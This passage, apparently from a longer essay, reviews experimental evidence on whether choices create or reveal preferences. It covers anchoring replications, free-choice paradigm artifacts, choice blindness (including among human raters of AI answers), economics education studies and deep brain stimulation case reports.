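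| 50 cents | 59.60 | 25.20 |

The 50-cent question raised demands by 50% over the 10-cent question in the original experiment and by 29% in the Bologna replication. The Bologna difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.253), and it vanished without a rule, copied from the original, that counted every demand above 100 cents as 101. Maniadis and colleagues concluded that anchoring effects on valuations are real but probably smaller than first estimated, and warned against putting much weight on one small experiment.

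In the blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued that the Bologna result was not a failure to replicate. Nearly half the Bologna demands were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to pull them down, and the results were too noisy to rule out an effect larger than the original. They also compared the anchor's effect with that of a longer sound. By Maniadis and colleagues' figures, going from 10 to 60 seconds raised demands by 134% in the original and 84% in Bologna, so the anchor had a bit over a third of the effect of duration in both studies. I find this a persuasive defence against the charge that the original was a fluke, but it doesn't establish that the effect is as large as the original suggests.

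The wider literature is mixed. Uri reproduces the social security result every year with his own students, who in 2013 priced a ticket to see Jerry Seinfeld. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe earlier anchoring results as inconsistent for preferences but robust for factual estimates. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects on judgments of all kinds, finds a large average effect that remains after correction for publication bias, but smaller or no effects when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake, both of which were true of the keyboard experiment.

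One explanation is that anchors work when people take them as information. In a 1999 experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of subjects said they thought an anchor based on their social security number was informative. A student who takes "50 cents" as a hint about the going rate is learning something, and her new price needn't be arbitrary.

But the people in the second experiment had just heard the scream, and it was equally unpleasant whatever anyone else charged to hear it. If a hint about the going rate could move their minimum price by half, they probably didn't have a precise minimum. So the evidence suggests that people had a rough range of prices in mind, not an exact one, even if the anchor was more informative than Ariely and colleagues thought. It doesn't support the stronger claim that people have no preferences at all, since they still wanted more money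 for a longer scream.

### Looking for the preference behind the mistakes

Economists who accept that context affects choices can still hope to recover a stable preference by correcting for mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman. The economist treats inconsistent choices as errors, works out what the person would have chosen without those errors, and uses the result to judge whether that person is better off.

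Infante and colleagues object that this assumes each person has an inner rational agent who knows what she wants but is hindered by faulty psychology. Psychologists have found processes that produce consistent choices in some conditions and inconsistent ones in others, but they have found no such agent. The consistent choices need explaining as much as the inconsistent ones.

They illustrate this with Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a supercomputer's memory and knowledge of every published fact. He knows exactly how each dessert would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he still feels drawn to whichever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If someone insisted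 that a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make up the missing part, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had it all along. So there may be no preference to reveal on the informed reading either.

The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice rules out this combination, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options.

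Savage redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, and saw that both choices depended on whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". On his account, reflection revealed what he really preferred. Infante and colleagues reply that he had found a third question he felt surer about and used it to override one of his earlier answers, though nothing in the theory justified trusting that question.

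Hausman first disputed the criticism, and in *On the Econ within* (2016) Infante and colleagues accepted that he didn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. By 2022 he had accepted their view of the inner agent, and he now justifies nudges without appealing to such an agent. He writes that economists who purify such choices are "inventing a preference ordering where none exists". He makes an exception for false beliefs. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine and didn't want poison, so once her belief is corrected, her existing preferences determine her choice. Infante and colleagues make a similar exception for people who overpay for electricity because the tariffs are confusing, since everyone prefers to pay less for the same electricity.

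*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist could then look for a set of preferences that fit together without supposing that an inner agent had reasoned its way to them. This seems to answer the charge of bad psychology, but Savage could have made his preferences consistent by changing the first one instead, and consistency alone doesn't determine which change would have been right.

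### When "created or revealed?" has no answer

These experiments suggest that a person can already have a preference at one level of detail but not at a finer one. Suppose a salesman talks a student into wanting the keyboard more than the trackball. We can sensibly ask whether he created that preference, because nearly all students ranked the two the same way whatever their social security numbers. If he talks her into valuing the keyboard at $40, the same question may have no answer, because her price that day might have been anything from $16 to $56. If she came away willing to pay $500, he would have done more than pick a point in that range.

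This matters for the economics student, who has split bills with her friends for years. A researcher might find out whether she secretly resented it. But she has probably never had to divide $10 from a psychologist with a stranger. If she constructs her answer on the spot in both September and December, a change of a dollar or two doesn't necessarily show that the course created or revealed anything lasting. It would be a mistake to study selfishness only with unfamiliar tasks.

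Suppose query theory is right and the course only taught her to think of her own payoff first. She already had all her reasons in September, and only their order has changed. If "already there" means a stored ranking, the course created her December preference. On the dispositional reading, the answer depends on whether the order in which she thinks of reasons is part of her character or a temporary habit. If full information would leave her torn, the informed reading gives no answer.

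People who rate answers for AI companies may be in the same position. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that raters often construct preferences on ambiguous or value-laden questions, but holds that training on these preferences can be defensible. A rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference with a definite strength, which gives A a lead of about 1.1 points in the standard formula for reward models. But a rater who mildly favours A every time would produce the same lead as one who feels strongly each time and changes sides with the wording. To tell these raters apart, a developer would need to ask the same question in several ways.

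## Experiments on whether choosing changes what people like

If people partly form their preferences when they have to choose, the choice may also affect what they like afterwards. Someone who hesitates between two posters and takes the Monet may later like it more than she did in the shop. Psychologists have tested this idea since 1956, but for most of that time they used a design that can't distinguish choices that change preferences from choices that only reveal them.

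### Rate, choose, rate again

The design is called the free-choice paradigm and comes from the psychologist Jack Brehm. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The "spread" is how far the chosen item rose plus how far the rejected item fell. If a participant moves the poster she chose from 7th place to 6th, and the one she rejected from 9th to 10th, her spread is 2.

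Dozens of studies found a positive average spread. Most psychologists explained it with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. According to this theory, the decision causes discomfort because the Monet has some faults and the rejected Van Gogh has some charms, and people relieve that discomfort by liking the Monet more and the Van Gogh less. Daryl Bem proposed a different explanation in 1967, called self-perception theory, which holds that people infer what they like from what they choose, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes from the stranger's choices.

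Both theories say that choosing changes the later ratings. But spread can also appear when nobody's liking has changed.

### What a choice tells the experimenter

Suppose that 100 people each rate two posters 7 out of 10. Their ratings are a bit careless. Half of them actually like the first poster at 8 and the second at 6, and the other half like the first at 6 and the second at 8. Each person chooses the poster she likes better. Everyone then rates the posters again, this time accurately, so each person's chosen poster goes up to 8 and her rejected poster goes down to 6. The average spread is 2, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

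The spread appears because the experimenter sorts the posters into "chosen" and "rejected" using the participants' preferences. If he averaged each poster's ratings without looking at the choices, both averages would stay at 7.

Chen and Risen (2010) were the first to establish this criticism, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. In their clearest example, a child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally. She picks the apple over the banana, then chooses between the banana and the cherry. If rejecting the banana made her like it less, she should tend to take the cherry. But it would be wrong to assume that, without any such change, half of all children would take the banana.

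That would be right only if the children were indifferent between the fruits or picked at random. If a child has even a slight order of preference, there are six possible orders, and picking the apple over the banana rules out three of them. The remaining orders are:

- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

Cherry ranks above banana in two of the three orderings, so about a third of the children should take the banana even if their preferences never change.

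Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom had run this experiment in 2007 with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, using stickers and M&Ms. Children who had made the first choice took the "banana" 37% of the time. In a control condition where the experimenter gave them the first item at random, children took the "banana" 53% of the time. Egan and colleagues compared the 37% with 50% and concluded that choosing had changed the children's preferences. They should have compared it with a third. Children with fixed preferences who chose against them about 6% of the time would take the "banana" 37% of the time, so the result is not evidence that preferences changed.

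The same problem affects the traditional design with ratings. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated an experiment with ten participants and 80 items 10,000 times. They gave each simulated participant fixed preferences and added random noise to the ratings and choices. The ratings of chosen items rose and those of rejected items fell. This spread was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, a pattern researchers had long treated as a sign of dissonance. An easy choice adds little information to the first ratings, so it produces little artificial spread.

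The artifact also weakens some of the most surprising evidence, including a 2001 study that found spread in amnesic patients. The study seemed to show that people adjust their preferences without remembering what they chose. Izuma and Murayama point out that the artifact can appear before people have made a choice, so it doesn't depend on remembering one.

### Letting some people choose last

Chen and Risen based a control condition on that last point. They had 80 students at the University of Chicago rank fifteen postcard-sized art prints. Half of them chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th, then ranked all fifteen again. The other half ranked the prints twice before making the same choice, which they hadn't known was coming.

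A late choice can't affect a ranking that the student has already given, but it still reveals which print she liked better. The late choosers' spread therefore shows how much spread comes from that information alone. A second study repeated the comparison with 100 students.

| | Students per group | Spread when the choice came between the rankings | Spread when the choice came last |
|---|---|---|---|
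| Study 1 | 40 | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Study 2 | 50 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In study 1, the late choosers showed about 80% as much spread as the early choosers, and the difference was not significant. Researchers who used a control group that never chose had traditionally kept everyone in that group but usually dropped the participants who picked their lower-ranked item, about a quarter of the total. When Chen and Risen analysed their own data that way, they got a "significant" effect of choosing (p = .046).

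Study 1 may have been a weak test of dissonance. Students made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they picked, so a student had about an 8% chance of getting the print she chose in the critical pair. In study 2, Chen and Risen promised students the print they chose. This time early choosers showed a full rank more spread than late choosers, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06).

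These studies were too small to show that the effect isn't real, though they are often remembered as showing that. The difference in study 1 was 0.45 of a rank, with a margin of error of about 1.3 ranks, so it is compatible with the difference of a full rank found in study 2. Averaging the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an extra spread of about 0.8 of a rank, with a margin of error that only just includes zero.

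The late choosers had ranked the prints twice before choosing, and the control also assumes that this practice did not make their choices more or less informative. There is little sign that it did in study 1, where 28% of late choosers and 30% of early choosers went against their first ranking.

### A theorem that was wrong as stated

Chen and Risen also published a mathematical proof. It was supposed to show that people with fixed preferences always produce positive spread, on average, if three conditions hold:

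1. Ratings are an unbiased measure of preferences.
2. People are more likely than not to choose what they prefer.
3. Ratings contain some error.

*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that this is false. The proof assumes that if someone first rates one item two points above another, her second ratings will also be two points apart on average. They usually won't be, because the experimenter selected the pair for its two-point gap, and some of that gap is probably luck that won't repeat.

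Their counterexample has two items. The first is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the rater, with equal probability, and the second is worth 2, 3 or 4. Suppose that people's preferences never change, that each rating is one point too high 20% of the time and one point too low 20% of the time, and that people choose the item they like less 10% of the time. Among pairs in which the second item first scored two points higher, the average gap shrinks from 2 to about 1.67 on the second rating. Most people choose the higher-rated item, and for them a shrinking gap counts as negative spread. By Alós-Ferrer and Shi's formulas, the average spread for these pairs is −0.2. Under the same assumptions, pairs that first received equal ratings have an average spread of about +0.47.

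Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved the result for pairs with equal first ratings. Their version keeps the first two conditions, drops the third, and adds the conditions that people who rate two items equally don't always like them equally and that errors in the ratings and in the choice are independent of one another. The result should also hold for pairs whose first ratings are close enough, though how close depends on the rating scale.

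Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the free-choice paradigm is flawed, but argue that the old literature is still informative. If the artifact can be positive or negative, they argue, then decades of almost uniformly positive results suggest that something else was increasing the spread. This argument seems weak. Dissonance researchers deliberately used pairs with close ratings, where the artifact tends to be positive, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi mention that negative results may have gone unpublished. In both of Chen and Risen's studies, late choosers had clearly positive spread for prints two ranks apart. The error in the proof doesn't affect the late-choice control, which measures the artifact directly, whatever its sign.

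### Choices that people only think they made

Another way around the problem is to make sure the choice contains no information about the participant's preferences. In Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, 21 people rated how happy they would be to holiday in each of 80 places. They then took part in what they believed was a study of subliminal decision making. The researchers told them that two destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. In fact the screen showed nonsense symbols. After each press, two real names appeared, such as Greece and Thailand, with a star over the one the participant had supposedly picked.

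Ratings of the "chosen" destinations then went up, while ratings of the rejected ones stayed the same. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and neither rating changed. This design removes Chen and Risen's artifact, since a person's preference for Greece can't guide a choice between two strings of symbols. But the evidence is thin, because the samples were small, the holidays were hypothetical, and the difference between the rating changes for chosen and rejected places didn't reach conventional significance.

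In choice blindness experiments, people make a real choice and then get the wrong item. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 11% of the 120 swaps straight away and another 9% when they saw the original face again to rate it. For a further 13%, they said afterwards that something had seemed odd.

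Later in the session, participants chose from the same pairs again, with no tricks, and then rated every face separately.

| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face as the first time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Final rating of the face first chosen, minus that of the other | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

When participants hadn't noticed the swap, they returned to their original choice 43.8% of the time, so they now slightly favoured the face they had turned down. Johansson and colleagues based the table's figures on all swaps, including those that people noticed, which avoids a new selection problem. They also randomized which choices to swap, so the first choice contained the same sort of information in both columns.

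This is the most striking evidence that people can come to prefer something because they believe they chose it. The 93% also suggests that participants had a fairly definite preference in most pairs, so the swap changed an answer they would otherwise have repeated. But the belief may not have been the only cause, because participants also held the photograph, explained what they liked about it, and rated it. After praising a face aloud, they might have wanted to stay consistent in front of the same experimenter.

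Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in the task that AI companies use to collect human feedback. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each, and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page showed her an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet, and she praised it as "specific and accurate".

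The 91% probably overstates how much people missed, because 40% of the participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine of them described the trick afterwards without having objected to any swap. Wu argues that the results cast doubt on the labels used to train AI systems. But in ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers, and the company records the choice before anyone could swap them. The experiment is better evidence that a rater's explanation can't confirm that a label reflects what she preferred. It didn't test whether raters came to prefer the swapped answers, which Johansson and colleagues did test with faces.

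### How large is the remaining effect?

Researchers usually compare such effects using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. A meta-analysis of traditional free-choice studies had found an average d of 0.61. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the artifact and got 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using corrected versions of the free-choice paradigm. They found an effect size (d) of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence of publication bias. Chen and Risen's second study comes out at about 0.38 on the same scale, which suggests that their marginal result was roughly the right size and that their samples were too small to establish it.

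An average over corrected studies is reliable only if the corrections work. In 2012 Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proposed comparing two equally rated items that are never paired with each other. One is paired with a more attractive item, so people are expected to reject it, and the other with a less attractive item, so people are expected to choose it. Izuma and Murayama argued that some of the artifact remains if researchers discard the items involved whenever someone doesn't choose as expected. The effect remained in a check that kept all the items, which avoids this problem. The claim that choosing has some effect on later ratings now seems well supported, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

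A large study of paid choices found no evidence that choosing changes preferences. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) recruited 840 people in Britain for a preregistered online experiment, committing to their analysis before collecting the data. Each participant made 16 choices between lotteries, and the researchers paid out one of those choices at random.

One lottery offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first saw it next to an obviously worse lottery, for example one with only a 27% chance of £4.70, so anyone who wanted more money would choose the original. Others first saw it next to an obviously better one, so they would reject it. Everyone then chose between the original and a new lottery with a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70, where neither was obviously better. The experiment used eight such sets of lotteries.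 Because the researchers randomly decided who would choose the original lotteries and who would reject them, the first choices contained no information about participants' tastes.

The analysis excluded everyone who had ever picked an obviously worse lottery, leaving 586 people. The 298 who had first chosen the original lotteries later chose them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and the 288 who had first rejected them did so 6.02 times. In a separate baseline group that had not seen the original lotteries before, the average was 6.06. Putting the excluded people back in made no difference.

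In four of the eight sets, people chose the original lottery between 86% and 98% of the time whatever they had done before, so those sets could hardly have shown an effect. In the four harder sets, people who had first chosen the original picked it about two percentage points more often, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect in this setting, but weaker evidence against a small one.

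These results don't contradict the meta-analysis, because Alós-Ferrer and Granic deliberately tested what they call "mere" choices. Someone who takes a 32% chance of £4.70 over a 27% chance of the same prize gives up nothing, so she has no dissonance to reduce. She also knows why she chose it and learns nothing about her tastes. In the free-choice paradigm, a participant has to give up something she likes, and in the blind-choice experiment, she believes that her choice reveals something about her. Choosing may affect liking only under one of these conditions. The studies also differ in whether they used money, whether payments were real, and whether they measured later choices or ratings, and any of these differences might explain the different results.

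The largest recent replication in this field tested a related design, induced compliance, in which people write an essay against their own views. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Dissonance theory predicts that people will move towards the essay's position more if they feel free to refuse than if they feel obliged to write it. The replication did not find this difference.

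This damages the theory that most psychologists used to explain spread, but it is little evidence on whether the spread is real, since nobody in the replication chose between two items and rated them again. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) agree in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, that they had not disproved dissonance theory. A reanalysis, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, found that attitude change was related to how much choice participants said they had felt. The laboratories hadn't randomized that feeling, though, so the relationship may reflect other differences between people.

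### What the late-choice control leaves open

Suppose choosing does add one rank of spread, as in Chen and Risen's second study. Subtracting the late choosers' spread removes what a choice reveals to the experimenter and leaves the effect of choosing on what the participant later expresses. Like the 4 points in the economics example, this effect could come from a new preference or from an existing one that something had kept from showing. The control doesn't separate these two, because the late choosers gave their second ranking before choosing.

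*Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) describes how the second possibility might work. Someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly, mostly because both taste good. Taste doesn't help her choose between them, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. Health is still on her mind when she rates them again, and she now rates the orange higher. A late chooser would give her second rating before thinking about health, so the control would correctly show that choosing made a difference. But the woman may have cared about her health for years. In that case her preference for the orange is new in the same limited way as a preference for fluoride toothpaste, and choosing reminded her of something she already wanted.

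Lee and Holyoak (2024) found some support for this account. Spread was greater when each option was better in a different respect, for instance when one snack was tastier and the other more nutritious. You would expect people to look for further considerations in such choices. But dissonance theory makes a similar prediction, because these choices also involve giving up something good.

Choosing might also just make people's ratings more accurate. Perhaps the student likes each print as much as before, but comparing two of them closely gives her a clearer idea of how much she likes each. In Izuma and Murayama's simulations, the spread grew when the second ratings contained less noise. So if early choosers rate the prints more accurately the second time than late choosers do, they could show more spread without any change in what they like.

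Lee and Pezzulo doubt that clearer recognition can explain the data. They cite an earlier analysis in which ratings given after a choice contained more information about that choice than ratings given before it. This wouldn't happen if the ratings were equally noisy at both times, but it doesn't clearly rule out improved accuracy, because more accurate ratings would also contain more information about the choice.

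Blind choice separates creating a preference from revealing one better than the late-choice control does, because chance determines which option the participant thinks she chose. If she has a hidden preference for Greece over Thailand, the star will still appear over Greece only about half the time. Bringing out such preferences would therefore raise the starred destination's rating in about half of cases and lower it in the other half, with no change on average. Sharot and colleagues found that ratings of starred destinations rose on average. If that result holds, it is hard to explain as the experiment bringing out existing preferences between the destinations.

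She may have looked for reasons to like Greece because the star was over it, and she would have found reasons to like Thailand if the star had been there instead. The reasons were already hers, but the star's position determined which country she came to favour. This looks like a small case of preference creation. Sharot and colleagues mention that self-perception theory would explain it as a mistake in which the participants thought they were learning what they preferred and updated their ratings to match.

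None of these experiments shows a change in anyone's underlying preferences. Most measured liking for faces, snacks or posters within a single session. Sharot and other colleagues retested people three years later, but Izuma and Murayama note that the study reported no significant difference from the late-choice control then. The comparison was also poor by then, because the same people had made the early choices on the first day and the late choices three years later.

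## Field studies, patients and what changed people say

An economics degree, an electrode in the brain or a chronic illness might change a person's character, which we wouldn't expect a minute spent choosing a poster to do. Researchers have studied what people say and do before and after all three, although they can rarely assign people to them at random.

### Economics students

Researchers have studied courses like the one in Paul and Healy's thought experiment. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people money to divide between a private account, which paid back every dollar, and a public account, which the experimenters multiplied and shared equally among the group. The group does best if everyone puts everything into the public account, but each person does best by putting everything into the private one. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan,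 1993) reports that economics graduate students contributed an average of 20% of their money to the public account, while the other subjects contributed 49%.

The other subjects were high school students and undergraduates, half of them female, while economics graduate classes were mostly male. This difference matters because men cooperated less than women in Frank and colleagues' own experiment. The researchers had students meet in threes and then play a prisoner's dilemma once with each of the other two. Both players got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected, but a lone defector got $3 and the other player got nothing. Players could not find out afterwards what their partners had done. The table gives the percentage of choices that were defections.

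| | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Students could promise to cooperate | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| No promises allowed | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| No promises, first two years of college | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| No promises, last two years of college | 70.0% | 40.2% |

Economics majors were still about 17 percentage points more likely than other students to defect when Frank and colleagues controlled for sex, year and type of game. But the gap nearly vanished when students could make promises, even though nobody could enforce them. If the majors simply cared more about their own payoff, they should have broken their promises more often.

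Two obvious explanations for these gaps are that selfish people choose economics (selection) and that economics makes people selfish (indoctrination). The last two rows are weak evidence of a training effect, because other students defected less in later years while economics majors hardly changed, but the rows compare different students. Even if training does explain the pattern, it may have kept economics majors from becoming more cooperative as other students did, without creating or revealing any selfishness.

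Frank and colleagues also questioned the same students in September and again in December. They asked how likely the students were to report a billing error in their favour or return a lost envelope containing $100, and how likely other people were to do so. The shift towards predicting less honest behaviour was largest among students of an economist who stressed game theory, smaller among students of an economist who specialised in Maoist China, and smallest among astronomy students. But half the questions were about other people, so part of this shift was in what students believed rather than what they wanted.

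#### Selection before the first lecture

Real donations give better evidence on selection. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich had to decide whether to give 7 francs to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, analysed 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students. Overall, 61.8% of economics and business students gave to at least one fund, compared with 68.7% of the rest. Teaching can't explain all of this gap, because it already existed when new students made their first decision, before they had heard any economics lectures (68.0% against 72.8%). The gap did not steadily widen afterwards.

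Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used similar records from the University of Washington. They found selection among economics majors, and a training effect only among students who took economics classes but majored in something else. Bauman (2011), in *The Dismal Education*, reports that the university asked 8,743 students each quarter for $3 for WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 for a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. About 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

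The classes might have created a selfish preference in the non-majors that the majors had all along, or they might equally have removed the non-majors' guilt about keeping their money, which the majors no longer felt.

The classes may also have changed what students thought of the two groups. In the comments on Bauman's blog post *discuss my ny times op ed here* (2011), a reader suggested that students had learned that the groups weren't worth funding. Bauman replied that this was possible, though harder to argue for the tuition group. He quoted the paper's remark that students might give less to a group like WashPIRG because they had become "more educated". He told another reader that the explanation was "in an important way unknowable and untestable". That seems too pessimistic, because a university could ask students what they think of each group, or let them name the cause that gets their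 $3. If economics classes reduced giving even to causes that students had picked themselves, a lower opinion of the cause would be a poor explanation.

#### Following the same students

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, measured students' preferences directly with games for real money. They surveyed students at the start and end of a semester, in four intermediate microeconomics classes and one nutrition class, and estimated a difference in differences:

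outcome = student's own level + β × (economics student, end of semester) + change shared by everyone + error

Suppose that economics students give away $4.00 at the start of the course and $3.80 at the end, while nutrition students give away $4.50 and then $4.40. The 50-cent gap at the start is selection. Giving fell by 20 cents among the economics students and 10 cents among the others, so β, the estimated effect of the economics course, is −10 cents. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the course.

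*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) reports that, among 207 students, those taking economics started out slightly less generous and much more favourable to markets. But the courses had no discernible effect on generosity or on how selfish students expected others to be. The one possible exception was support for a harsh statement about restricting immigration. Slides for an earlier version, *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019), report that this support rose by 0.33 standard deviations relative to the nutrition class, with a standard error of 0.13. The p-value was 0.09 after a correction for testing many outcomes.

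That version had only 46 nutrition students. If the other outcomes were about as noisy, an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation could easily have gone undetected. Students in intermediate courses have also usually taken introductory economics, so any change might have happened earlier.

A natural experiment in China covers a longer exposure. Chen, Lin and Wang (2021), in *The causal impact of economics education on decision-making*, compared students who narrowly met the exam cutoff for economics and business majors with students who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from their degrees. Those in economics and business showed no significant change in social preferences, but were more likely to believe that other people behave selfishly. This belief alone could lead a student to cooperate less, even if what she wants has not changed. When Frank and colleagues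 asked students what they would do if they knew their partner would defect, 66 out of 72 said they would defect too.

In *Side Effects May Include Selfishness?*, Dzionek-Kozłowska, Malaczewski and colleagues (2025) also found no sign that studying economics lowers expected honesty among 530 second-year students in seven programmes, although they surveyed each student only once.

#### A lesson that works within the hour

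The only experiment here with random assignment found a large effect. Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, had 276 students play several games, read a short lesson on a screen, and play again. One lesson explained how to play if everyone tries only to maximise their own payment. In the dictator game, where one person divides $20 with another who has no say, students who read this lesson cut their gifts by 36%, from $4.89 to $3.10. Students who read a neutral lesson about how economists design games cut theirs by 7%.

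A page of text is unlikely to have replaced anyone's underlying preferences. The lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played", so students may have taken it as advice about what the exercise was for. Students who had already studied economics or game theory responded at least as strongly as the others. If a first exposure permanently created a selfish preference or removed an inhibition, a second exposure should have less effect. A temporary change in how students saw the game explains this better than either permanent change, and it is consistent with Girardi and colleagues, who found no effect over a semester.

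Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, come closest to measuring underlying preferences. They had 218 students in Berlin play dictator games and similar games in 2010. First-term business students were roughly twice as likely as first-term social work students to leave the other person nothing, and final-term business students were about three times as likely. Yet first-term and final-term business students did not differ significantly on standard questionnaires about broad values. Petersen and colleagues suggest that training changes behaviour in a narrow sense without changing values. They may be right, but they compared 60 first-term students with 54 different final-term students, so they could have missed a moderate change in values.

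These studies support selection fairly well but give only weak evidence of a lasting training effect. Even if the training effect is real, none of the designs distinguishes a new preference from an existing one that was unblocked, because β measures only the change in what students express.

### Preferences that depend on a current

In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. Doctors can adjust or switch off the pulses, so they can compare the same person with and without stimulation, which isn't possible with a course.

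*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was treated with electrodes that stimulated his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit. He had previously liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. Some months after treatment began, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" and found it deeply moving. He then listened to almost nothing but Cash, and didn't tire of it. When the stimulator ran down or went off by accident, he went back to his old favourites.

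The reversal is good evidence that the stimulation mattered. If he had come to like Cash with age, or if the surgery itself had changed his taste, a flat battery would have made no difference. The reversal also counts against one kind of revelation, in which a treatment teaches someone what he likes, because a person who has learned that he loves a singer should still know it after the stimulation stops.

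But reversal does not distinguish creating a preference from lifting an inhibition, however many times the device is switched on and off. Suppose, using the numbers from the economics example, that the current suppresses an inhibition of 4. His liking for Cash then goes from 7 − 4 = 3 to 7 when the device is turned on, and returns to 3 when it is turned off. If the current instead raises the underlying liking from 3 to 7 for as long as it flows, the scores are also 3, 7 and 3.

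The man's severe illness is a plausible candidate for the inhibition. It might have kept him from enjoying music, and it could have returned whenever the current stopped. But this doesn't explain why he gave up the Rolling Stones. If the illness had been suppressing his enjoyment of music in general, relief from it should have made him enjoy his old favourites more too.

The patient heard "Ring of Fire" by chance, which suggests a more useful test than switching the device off. Researchers could play unfamiliar singers to such a patient in random order while the device is on. If he became devoted to whichever singer he heard first, chance would have determined which singer he preferred, as the star on the screen determined preferences in the blind-choice experiment. That would be evidence that the treatment created the preference. If he ignored everyone except singers who sounded like Cash,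 he may already have had a taste for that kind of voice. With only one patient and no planned comparison, either explanation is possible.

In a Dutch case from 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues treated a 62-year-old man severely disabled by Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus relieved his motor symptoms, but he later became manic and ran up serious debts. Medication didn't control the mania, and his doctors found no setting that relieved one condition without bringing back the other. With the device on, he could move but was manic enough to need committal to a psychiatric hospital. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, when he was bedridden but competent to decide, and he chose to have it on and live in the hospital.

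With the device off, he expressed a meta-preference, a preference about which state to be in. He could have held it while disliking much of what he wanted when manic. The device gave him movement and mania together, and he may have accepted the mania in order to get out of bed. His choice therefore doesn't show that he had always wanted to live as he did when manic.

The mania could be described either way. Someone who spends recklessly only under stimulation may have a desire that the current produces, or an ordinary desire to spend that he normally keeps in check. Self-control complicates the idea of unblocking, because the restraint may be as much a part of the person's character as the desire. We may say that a treatment that removes a man's fear of what others think lets him be himself, but one that removes his prudence takes away something he valued, even if he already had every desire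 he then acts on.

### Patients whose standards change

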